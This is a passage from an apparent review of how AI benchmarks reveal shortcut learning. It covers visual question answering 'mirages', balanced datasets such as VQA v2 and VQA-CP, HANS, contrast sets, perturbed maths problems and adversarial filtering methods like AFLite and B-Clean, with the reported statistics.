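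Records of a model's work can sometimes show that it used an image. *VIALS-AA* (November 2026), from the model-evaluation company Artificial Analysis, includes a task about the position of a faint protein spot in a laboratory image. Claude Sonnet 5.5 enlarged the image, measured the spot's position against the scale and calculated the right answer. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times but got the answer wrong, apparently because it relied on the printed label next to the spot, so its mistake also came from the image. However, these models had image-processing tools, and a few such records can't show how often models look this carefully.

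### Looking for mirages inside a model

A more general approach is to look for signs of a mirage in the numbers a model computes internally while it has the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried this on two openly available models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a reply from those numbers.

To get labelled examples for the probes, Ben-Levi and colleagues asked each question with and without the image, because a reply alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said, without the image, that it couldn't answer or was unsure. To keep the probes from just learning the topic, they also reworded questions and collected pairs in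 which two versions of the same question about the same image had different labels.

Probes trained on these pairs, using the activations passed from layer to layer, were right 65–75% of the time for Ovis and 57–72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark. Guessing would be right half the time. A classifier given only the text of the replies did worse than the probes, so the probes probably used information beyond the wording.

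Accuracy rose as high as 97% when the probes used the difference between a model's activity with the image and without it. But the researchers had made the labels by comparing the replies with and without the image, and they recorded the activity as the model processed the whole conversation, including its reply. Two nearly identical replies should produce similar activity, so the high accuracy may largely reflect how the researchers made the labels.

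The labels are also the experiment's main weakness. If an X-ray shows what the question suggests, a model that uses the X-ray may give the same answer, in the same words, as it would without it. The experiment would count that answer as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the experiment never tested the model with the wrong image, which could have shown whether it was using the image at all.

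Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms a false internal representation of an image and answers from that. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text reveals least. Knowing the question lowered the probability that Ovis assigned to the right answer on that benchmark but raised it on the other two. If the model was getting little from the text, it might have been using a false representation of an image. But accuracy didn't improve when the researchers trained probes only on questions from the other benchmarks that seemed to require the image. It should have improved if this selection had isolated one kind of mirage. They describe the distinction as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational.

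Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use a separate image-and-text network, rather than the model's internal activity, to check whether the image is relevant to the question. They withhold the answer if it isn't. In tests of 14 models, this reduced mirage rates from 57–75% to 7.5%. The check can detect a blank or unrelated image, but it can't determine whether the model used a relevant one.

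Stronger evidence comes from examples in which the text and the picture suggest different answers. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 video clips of people whose words suggest the opposite of what they feel, as in sarcasm. Three small open models judged the speakers' feelings from the silent video, and then again with a transcript. Adding the transcript lowered their accuracy by 46 to 53 points, so on many clips the models were right with the video alone and wrong once they also had the words. A blind test couldn't have revealed this drop, though its size is a poor guide to ordinary videos because the researchers deliberately selected clips whose words mislead language models.

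## Tests built so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer

In both the video clips with misleading words and the pictures of cats in elephant skin, the shortcut and the intended solution lead to different answers, so a model's answer indicates which one it followed. The model also gets its full input, so the result doesn't depend on how it reacts to a missing image. To build such a test for visual question answering, researchers needed pictures for which the usual answer to a question is wrong.

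### A second picture for each question

Zhang and colleagues paid workers to change each of VQA's clip-art scenes as little as possible so that the answer to a yes/no question switched. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could move the sun into open sky. Photographs are much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a different photograph that changed the answer. This produced VQA v2, which has about 1.1 million question-image pairs.

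For each question in VQA v1, a worker saw the answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the question's original photograph, as measured by an object-recognition network. The worker had to choose one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, "What is the woman doing?" needs a photograph with a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph. The original and new photographs form a complementary pair.

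For 22% of the questions, workers found no usable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the object the question asked about was so small that the similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases a different answer was rare, as with bananas that aren't yellow, so some of the strongest priors remained. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer was the same for both photographs.

Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each question separately because balancing them only across the whole dataset wouldn't have removed the language priors. Balancing across the dataset would have been easier, for example by dropping questions until "yes" and "no" were equally common. But suppose half the questions ask whether there is a clock, and the answer is always "yes", while the other half ask whether it is raining, and the answer is always "no". The answers are balanced, with an entropy H(A)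 of 1 bit, but each can be predicted from the question alone, so H(A|Q) is 0 and a model can ignore the image without losing accuracy. If each question instead came with one "yes" picture and one "no" picture, H(A|Q) would also be 1 bit, and a model would need the image to do better than chance.

They then compared models trained on either version of the dataset. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
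|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Simple model with image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

The 2016 winner's accuracy fell from 60.36% to 54.22% on the balanced data, with the largest drop on yes/no questions (81.20% to 70.40%). Training on v2 raised it to 59.14%, but v2 has about twice as many training examples as v1. With a balanced training set of roughly the original size, the winner reached only 56.08%, so more than half of the recovery came with the extra data.

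The question-only model still scored 43.01% on v2, even though the dataset is balanced. A model that ignores the image could score at least 56%. Of every 100 original questions, 22 have one photograph and 78 have two, which makes 178 question-photograph combinations. Such a model could get all 22 unpaired ones right and one from each of the 78 pairs, for a total of 100. It could get more right because some pairs turned out to have the same answer for both photographs.

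### Scoring both pictures together

Pair accuracy removes the credit for getting one picture of each pair right. A model earns a point only if it answers correctly for both:

pair accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ C₁C₂,

where *N* is the number of pairs, and C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the model's answer is correct for the first and second picture and 0 if it isn't.

A model that ignores the image must score zero. Its answer depends only on the question, so it gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair. C₁ is 1 only if that answer is correct for the first picture, and C₂ is 1 only if it is correct for the second. No answer is correct for both, so at least one of C₁ and C₂ is 0, and so is their product. Every pair therefore adds zero to the sum.

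The proof requires the model to always give the same answer to the same input, so Ye and colleagues state the result for models that don't choose their answers at random. A model that chose "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would get both pictures right in a quarter of yes/no pairs. The proof also requires that the two pictures have no correct answer in common. In VQA v2, this means leaving out pairs with matching answers and not giving the usual credit for minority answers.

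Zhang and colleagues kept only clip-art pairs with opposite majority answers. Pair accuracy separated their models far better than ordinary accuracy did on the balanced test set:

| Model | Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | balanced | 63.33 | 0 |
| Question and scene | original | 68.08 | 9.84 |
| Question and scene | balanced | 74.65 | 34.73 |

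The model trained on the original data was less than 7 points behind the one trained on balanced data in ordinary accuracy, but it got both scenes right in fewer than a third as many pairs. Goyal and colleagues found a similar contrast with photographs. One model trained on v1 scored 50.31% on v2 but answered correctly for both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs, and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. Training on balanced data raised the share of correct pairs to 17.7%.

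If a model meets these conditions, any pair accuracy above zero proves that its answers depend on the image, but it doesn't show which part. For instance, if workers usually turned a "yes" scene into a "no" scene by removing things, a model could do well by checking how full the scene is. When Ye and colleagues generated their own pairs of coordinate plots, they therefore checked that simple classifiers couldn't tell the two versions apart.

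### Changing which answers are common

In VQA v2, the most common answers to each type of question are still similar in training and testing, so a model can gain from learning them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this advantage by dividing the existing questions so that the common answers differ between training and testing. They made a new dataset this way from each version of VQA and called them VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

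They first grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white". A greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead, then assigned each whole group to either training or testing. It put one group in the test set, then added to the training set whichever unassigned group covered the most words still missing from training. It repeated these steps until the test set had about a third of the data, then added the rest to training.

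The training data needs to include the words used in test answers, because a model can't be expected to answer "black" if it has never come across the word. In VQA-CP, a model may have learned "black" from other types of question, but "white" is the more common training answer to questions that begin "What color is the". In the first version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing.

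Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested several models on VQA v2 and then did the same on VQA-CP v2:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Simple model with image | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| 2016 challenge winner | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The rule in the first row should score zero on VQA-CP, since no group appears in both the training and test sets. It scores slightly above zero because the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed.

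The winner's fall from 59.71% to 36.33% came mostly from yes/no questions, where it dropped from 77.91% to 41.01%, and number questions, where it dropped from 37.47% to 11.96%. On all other questions it lost only about 11 points. Coin flips would have scored at least about 50% on the yes/no questions, so the winner must have favored answers that were common in training.

These low scores don't show that the models never used the image. A model might look at a plate and guess the most common colour in training only when it can't make out the real one. That is a sensible guess, but VQA-CP is built to make it wrong.

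*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) points out that the answer frequencies in VQA-CP's training set are almost reversed in its test set, so a method can score well by favouring answers that were rare in training. Several training methods tuned to VQA-CP benefited from this. The dataset also has no validation set, so most developers used test scores to choose between versions of their models.

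### Sentences with the same words

In natural language inference, some shortcuts depend on how the premise and hypothesis match, so a hypothesis-only test can't find them. One such shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made only of words from the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that supported this rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

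They built an evaluation set called HANS to test for this rule and two narrower ones. Under the narrower rules, a premise entails any unbroken string of its words, or any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. The researchers wrote templates and filled them with suitable words to make 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which follow the rules and half of which break them. Here are examples that break each rule, with BERT's accuracy in per cent after training on MultiNLI:

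| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Accuracy where the rule works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| Unbroken string | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| Complete unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI itself. On HANS, its separate scores for the two halves show that it nearly always chose "entailment". Its average over both halves, about 55%, would not distinguish this from guessing between the two labels, which would score 50% in each half.

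The sentences were also harder for people. Online workers scored 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's lopsided errors.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data, and BERT scored almost 100% on HANS. To see whether it had learned only the templates, they retrained it with some of them left out. BERT got every example right for one missing template, which swapped the subject and object, but every example wrong for another, in which a passive sentence did entail the hypothesis. This was probably because the passive sentences in its training data never entailed the hypothesis. A high score on HANS is therefore weak evidence of the intended ability if the model has trained on similar sentences. HANS also covers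 only three related rules, so a model could pass it and still treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

### Small edits by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) start from real test examples, not templates. Experts, usually the makers of the dataset, make small edits to each example that typically change the right answer. The edits keep most of the original wording, including any artefacts, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its old answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

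One of their tasks is to work out which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Another task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. An edit might change "two" dogs to "three" in the sentence, or replace a photograph.

Contrast consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. It extends pair accuracy to larger groups. Gardner and colleagues tested strong models of the time on ten datasets, including these four:

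| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does a statement support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that other members of the team had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 for the models, so the edited examples weren't simply much harder.

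The film-review result is partly encouraging because BERT scored 84.2% on the edited reviews, while a model that always repeated its answer to the original review would have scored about 6%. However, the edits replaced phrases such as "fails miserably" with words such as "hilarious", so a program that counted positive words might also have classified many of the edited reviews correctly.

A low consistency score should be interpreted in light of set size, because consistency falls as sets get larger. A model that is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get both examples right in 64% of pairs but all four right in only 41% of sets of four. The phrase task has just one edited version per original. With unrelated errors, the model would have got both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it often kept the same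 choice when the phrase changed.

An expert needed one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours. No expert can write every possible variation. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model fails to follow the intended rule but can't confirm that the model follows it.

### Maths problems with new numbers

A language model may have trained on the problems in a public maths benchmark, or on many that resemble them. Changing the numbers in a problem makes a memorised answer wrong. Suppose a shop sells 40 hats in April and half as many in May, for a total of 60. If the 40 becomes 52, the steps stay the same but the answer becomes 78.

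In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated such changes. Their program works out the calculation behind a problem, substitutes other small numbers that make sense in the story, and calculates the new answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B) on three sets of word problems. On GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, the new numbers lowered accuracy by 12.16 to 25.82 points. On MAWPS and MultiArith, which have shorter and more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

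The GSM8K drop may overstate how much the models relied on familiar numbers. Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had first answered correctly, so accuracy on the originals was 100% by selection. A model that gets each problem right nine times in ten would lose about 10 points on a second attempt even with the original numbers. Automatic rewriting can also produce faulty problems, and the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers also change a problem's mathematical constraints. The altered problem may therefore be easier or harder than the original, even though Barker and colleagues avoided large numbers.

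Other alterations leave the answer unchanged. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used 4,473 tests made from 100 school maths problems. Some reworded a problem, added spelling mistakes or changed its layout. Others added irrelevant details or instructions that conflicted with the task. A separate group made the problem impossible to answer, and the right response was to say so.

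The stronger of the four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well with changes of wording, spelling and layout. GPT-4o mini also had trouble with added context, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled. When given conflicting instructions, every model fell below 80% of its original accuracy at some level of severity. All four also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer anyway.

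The first of these results is evidence against a shortcut based on exact wording, at least in the stronger models. The failures are harder to classify. A model that follows a misleading instruction may be able to do the maths and go wrong only in choosing between instructions. Calculating an answer to an impossible problem looks more like a shortcut, since nearly every school maths problem has an answer.

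Earlier studies found larger effects. Golsefid cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues in which changing the numbers by increasing amounts lowered accuracy by as much as 51.55%. Neither Barker and colleagues nor Golsefid tested any of the strongest models of late 2026, so their results can't establish how much the leading models depend on familiar problems. All these tests also use problems close to existing ones, so a model could pass by recognising a familiar type of problem and applying the usual steps. That may be all school maths requires, but the tests don't show whether the model could work out the steps for an unfamiliar type.

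### Shortcuts that use the image

VQA v2 and VQA-CP both target answers that come from the question alone, but a shortcut can also use the image. If the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, "tennis" is almost always right. A model that uses this shortcut has to detect the racket, but it doesn't have to work out what the question is about. It would answer "tennis" to "What sport field is in the background?" even if the racket is in front of a soccer field.

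In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2's training set for such rules. They listed the words in each question and the objects a detection program found in each image, then looked for combinations that often occurred with a particular answer. A rule had to apply to at least about eight training examples and be right for at least 30% of them. They found about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. The racket rule was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to and 99% of the 291 validation examples.

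They then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gave the wrong answer. These counterexamples make up the main part of a test called VQA-CE. On another 147,681 "easy" questions, at least one rule gave the right answer. The accuracies were:

| Model | All questions | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules combined | 42.26 | 61.13 | 0 |
| Question only | 44.12 | 58.61 | 11.59 |
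| UpDown | 63.52 | 76.69 | 33.91 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 80.50 | 39.24 |

UpDown applies attention to objects detected in the image, and ViLBERT was also trained on a large collection of captioned images before VQA v2. Both scored about 29 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. Methods tuned to VQA-CP raised UpDown's score on the counterexamples by half a point at most.

As with VQA-CP, part of the drop may come from reasonable guesses that the test makes wrong. The counterexamples also have less common answers, which are harder to learn. Comparing the models' answers with individual rules gives more direct evidence. One rule gives "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. Both models gave that answer for all 31 validation examples the rule applied to, including four where it was wrong. The question-only model never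 gave it for these examples, so this shortcut depends on the image. But Dancette and colleagues chose the rules that best matched the models from a large set, so some close matches could be coincidence.

VQA-CE can test models trained on the ordinary VQA v2, whereas VQA-CP requires retraining them on different data. It can also distinguish between models with similar overall scores. The model BLOCK, for example, beat UpDown by 0.37 points overall but scored a point lower on the counterexamples.

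Si and colleagues divided the problem further with VQA-VS, which has nine test sets for nine kinds of shortcut. These include the type of question, a keyword in it, the main object in the image, and combinations of them. For each kind, the researchers grouped test questions that shared the same cue, such as the keyword "banana", and kept those with answers that were rare for their group. The training data keeps its natural mix of answers, so there is no artificial reversal to exploit. Here are the scores of two models on the ordinary test and five of the nine sets:

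| Test set | UpDown | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 65.20 | 72.21 |
| Answer rare for the type of question | 32.43 | 36.46 |
| Answer rare for the keyword | 45.10 | 51.95 |
| Answer rare for the main object | 33.39 | 37.69 |
| Answer rare for the pair of main objects | 41.31 | 46.40 |
| Answer rare for question type, keyword and object together | 56.92 | 67.44 |

Every model scored lower on all nine sets than on ordinary questions. LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of paired text and images, scored highest on each set.

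The experiment can't show how much each shortcut contributes, because the object set and the question-type set overlap a lot. About 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object set, where they make up about half. Scores on the object set are nearly as low as those on the question-type set, but the low object scores could come largely from the shared questions, so they don't establish that models rely on objects almost as heavily as on the opening words.

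VQA-CE and VQA-VS both define shortcuts by words in the question and labelled objects in the image. Neither would identify a model that answers from the lighting or the camera angle, because object labels don't record these.

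## Removing predictable questions from a benchmark

When researchers built VQA-CE and VQA-VS, they had to decide in advance which kinds of cue to look for. Adversarial filtering uses a model to find predictable questions, so a benchmark's makers don't need to know what the cues are. They train a fairly simple model, called the probe, on some of the questions and have it answer the others. They then drop or rewrite the questions whose answers it predicts most easily, train a new probe on the revised set, and repeat until the probe has few cues left to use.

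### Filtering WinoGrande

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Language models had reached about 90% on a variant of the challenge, and the researchers doubted that the models were using common sense. They paid crowd workers to write new pairs like this, called twins, and kept about 53,000 questions after other workers had checked them.

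They used 6,000 of these to adapt the language model RoBERTa to the task and then threw them away. RoBERTa turned each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, then worked in rounds:

1. Train 64 linear classifiers to choose the right answer from the embedding, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions.
2. Have each classifier answer the questions it didn't train on.
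3. Score every question by the share of those answers that were right.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided they score at least 0.75.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers are trained without a typical question. If 40 of those 50 answer it correctly, its score is 0.8 and AFLite may remove it. The rounds stopped when fewer than 500 questions scored at least 0.75.

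AFLite kept 12,282 questions, a little over a quarter of the total. In one removed pair, a monkey plays with balls and ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one question and "dull" in the other. Matching "exciting" to the toy he likes and "dull" to the one he ignores gives the right answer both times. Whether this is a shortcut is debatable, since a person might reason in much the same way. AFLite's results don't resolve this, because its classifiers use embeddings of the whole question, and a question may be predictable because RoBERTa's embeddings capture its meaning.

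RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test questions, while people scored 94.0%. The model had trained on about 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had rejected. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance, but it scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered set. The filter had evidently removed most of what RoBERTa could learn from that many examples, but the scores don't show how much of this was cues and how much was common sense.

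AFLite also removed one question from many pairs of twins. Twins protect against cues because nearly the same words go with both answers, so a question left without its twin loses that protection. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of questions without a twin at about a third, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts it at slightly more than half.

### Stronger probes and harder questions

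Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, using embeddings from three different models. They then trained and tested RoBERTa on what each filter kept. The scores are in per cent:

| Version of SNLI | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Filtered with an older network (ESIM) | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
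| Filtered with BERT | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset the same size as the last version. Repeating the rounds also contributed to the drop. When the researchers removed the most predictable examples in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% instead of 62.6%.

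Some of the examples AFLite removed do seem to have taught models shortcuts. RoBERTa trained on a filtered SNLI did better on HANS, the test in which hypotheses reuse the premise's words without following from it. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% on hypotheses that copy an unbroken string of words from the premise. On two other collections of difficult examples, training on the filtered data improved accuracy only slightly or not at all.

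But people's scores also fell by 10 points, so the filter had removed some fair questions. One removed example describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, with the hypothesis "A man smiles", which is easy but valid. AFLite kept an example that describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". Its official label is "neutral", which many readers would dispute. Because the filter favours examples whose labels are hard to predict, it can also favour examples whose labels are questionable. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard genuinely easy examples, and suggest that future filters take human performance into account.

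### How BERT solved SWAG

Adversarial filtering began with *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which replaced predictable wrong answers instead of dropping whole questions. Each question gives a caption from a video and asks which of four endings comes next. The right ending is usually the real next caption, and the wrong ones were chosen from 1,023 candidates that a language model wrote for each question. In each round, classifiers learned to tell real endings from generated ones by stylistic features such as length and common words, and the program swapped the wrong endings that were easiest to detect for harder ones. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

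The best model the researchers tested scored 59.2%, against 88% for people. They warned that subtle artefacts probably remained, and BERT soon reached 86%.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how BERT scored well on SWAG. BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. Guessing would give 25%. BERT was largely distinguishing human-written endings from machine-written ones, and the models used to filter SWAG had been too weak to detect the difference.

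A better probe alone would not have fixed SWAG. When the researchers filtered again with BERT as the probe, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below roughly 75%, because the pool held too few endings that BERT would get wrong. Its accuracy fell below 30% when the endings came from GPT, a newer language model.

HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to test whether they were easy to detect. It also added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow and had people remove generated endings that sounded realistic. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. The researchers extrapolated that reaching human-level performance would take a billion hours on a graphics processor unless algorithms or hardware improved. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best score had reached 93% by 2022.

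The score of 93% may not reflect real progress in common sense, because Chandak and colleagues' options-only model came close to it. The endings therefore still contained plenty of cues. The filter had removed those that BERT could find, but later models could find others.

### Filtering with models that can't see

A text-only model is a natural way to find predictable questions in a visual benchmark, because it can't use the images. According to Brown and colleagues, MMStar excludes candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, and the final set was then chosen by hand. The first step in building MMMU-Pro was to remove the MMMU questions that text-only models answered correctly.

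MMStar's filtering still works fairly well against small models, while GPT-5.1 could answer nearly half of MMMU-Pro without images. These models differ too much for a fair comparison of the two benchmarks. Still, removing the questions that one generation of models can answer without images leaves many that a later generation may be able to answer, especially in a benchmark of expert knowledge.

Brown and colleagues used the answer patterns they had found in VSI-Bench to write filters by hand for each type of question. One filter removed questions about objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. Together the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The researchers released the rest as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

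They tested it on the version of LLaVA-Video-7B that they had trained on similar questions. They also tried an automated method that repeatedly removes the most predictable questions of each type, and random removal as a control:

| Questions kept | Blind score | Score with video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| 46%, by hand-written filters | 32.0 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| 46%, by automated filtering | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
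| 46%, at random | – | – | 12.4 |

The random control makes this result convincing, since any large cut changes a benchmark but only removing predictable questions widened the gap between the scores with and without video. The score with video fell too, because the filters removed questions that were easy either way. The first two rows imply that the model scored about 55.5% blind and 64.3% with video on the removed questions. Video added only about 9 points there, compared with nearly 17 on the questions that remained.

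The effect was smaller for most other models. Brown and colleagues tested seven models, and the gap widened by more than 4 points only for the two with the highest blind scores. The filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but 2% of the easy ones. The researchers therefore don't present the smaller set as a replacement for the original.

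### B-Clean and lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose a more drastic filter, B-Clean, for comparing a given group of models. They run every model on the benchmark without images, remove every question that any model gets right, and then compare the models on the remaining questions with the images included. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 74–77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

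B-Clean also removes questions that a model guesses correctly, so the three quarters it removed can include questions that need their images. Suppose a benchmark has five options per question and no cues, and three models guess independently. Each is wrong 80% of the time, so all three are wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the questions. B-Clean would remove the other 48.8%. With ten models, it would remove 89%.

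The numbers of questions that each model answered blind allow a further check. If all three models had found the same questions easy, B-Clean would have removed only as many as the best blind model answered. If their successes had been unrelated, it would have removed far more. Here is what it did remove, in per cent, beside those two cases and pure guessing (taking MMMU-Pro to have four options, as Asadi and colleagues describe it):

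| Benchmark | Removed | Pure guessing | Same questions easy for all | Successes unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77.0 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 79.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3 | 57.8 | 49.6 | 85.5 |

All three models beat chance on MicroVQA, so something in the text was helping them. But they mostly succeeded on different questions, and their correct answers overlapped hardly more than they would have if they were unrelated. Many of the questions B-Clean removed there must have been ones that one model got right by luck, or by using a clue or fact that the others didn't.

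The same selection distorts the scores with images. On what remained of MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.8% to 23.2% and GPT-5.1 from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. For example, a model might understand half the images in a five-option benchmark without cues, and otherwise give the same answer it would give without the image. It would score 50% from understanding and 10% from lucky guesses, or 60% in total. B-Clean keeps only the questions the model got wrong without the image, which removes the lucky guesses and lowers its score to 50%. A model that understood none of the images would fall from 20% to zero.

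Asadi and colleagues say that the new scores aren't absolute measures and are only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. They also report that the second and third models changed places on two of the three benchmarks. After cleaning, only about 10 questions separated them on MedXpertQA-MM and about 5 on MMMU-Pro, so their new order is uncertain.

Lucky guesses would remove far fewer questions if a blind answer counted only when the model got it right three times, with the options reordered each time. A model guessing at random would succeed on one question in 125, and three such models together would remove about 2.4% of the questions in a benchmark without cues.

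### What no filter can remove

The questions each of these filters removes depend on its probe. Brown and colleagues tried two probes on VSI-Bench. A language model selected 200 questions for removal, and a simpler program selected 1,000. The two lists shared 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe filtering as an arms race in which benchmark makers filter with the best available model and a stronger model solves the benchmark within a year or two. Accuracy on WinoGrande, for example, rose from 79% to 90% in about a year.

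HellaSwag proposes building a new dataset with the best current models whenever someone solves the old one, and regarding the task itself as solved only when no such dataset can be built. This is a reasonable plan for a research field, but a filtered benchmark is only known to be free of the cues that the model used to filter it could find.

There is also a statistical reason to expect leftover cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should reveal anything about the label. "Amazing" can appear in a hostile review, for example. They model a biased writer as someone who thinks of examples without bias, but rejects a fraction *r* of those that combine a certain word with a certain label, and thinks again. If there are two labels, the word then appears with the other label with probability

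1/(2 − *r*).

Rejecting one such example in ten gives 52.6% instead of 50%. With 100 examples containing the word, this difference would be indistinguishable from chance. With about 1,000, an ordinary significance test would detect it roughly half the time, and with 10,000, almost always. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore leaves the bias the same size but makes it easier to detect, and presumably easier for a model to learn. Gardner and colleagues found that even ordinary words in SNLI, such as "for", "to" and "near", were significant cues.

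Balancing every word across the labels would not remove every shortcut either. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean giving each pair both labels, which leaves nothing to learn. They doubt that any intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and still preserve the task, or that a filter could find it.

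The makers of a visual benchmark can stop a question's entire wording from predicting its answer, because the image still determines which answer is correct. VQA v2 tried to do this by pairing each question with two pictures that have different answers. A purely textual benchmark has no image to determine the answer, so its makers can't do the same. Even in a visual benchmark, the dilemma remains for shortcuts that combine the wording with part of the image.

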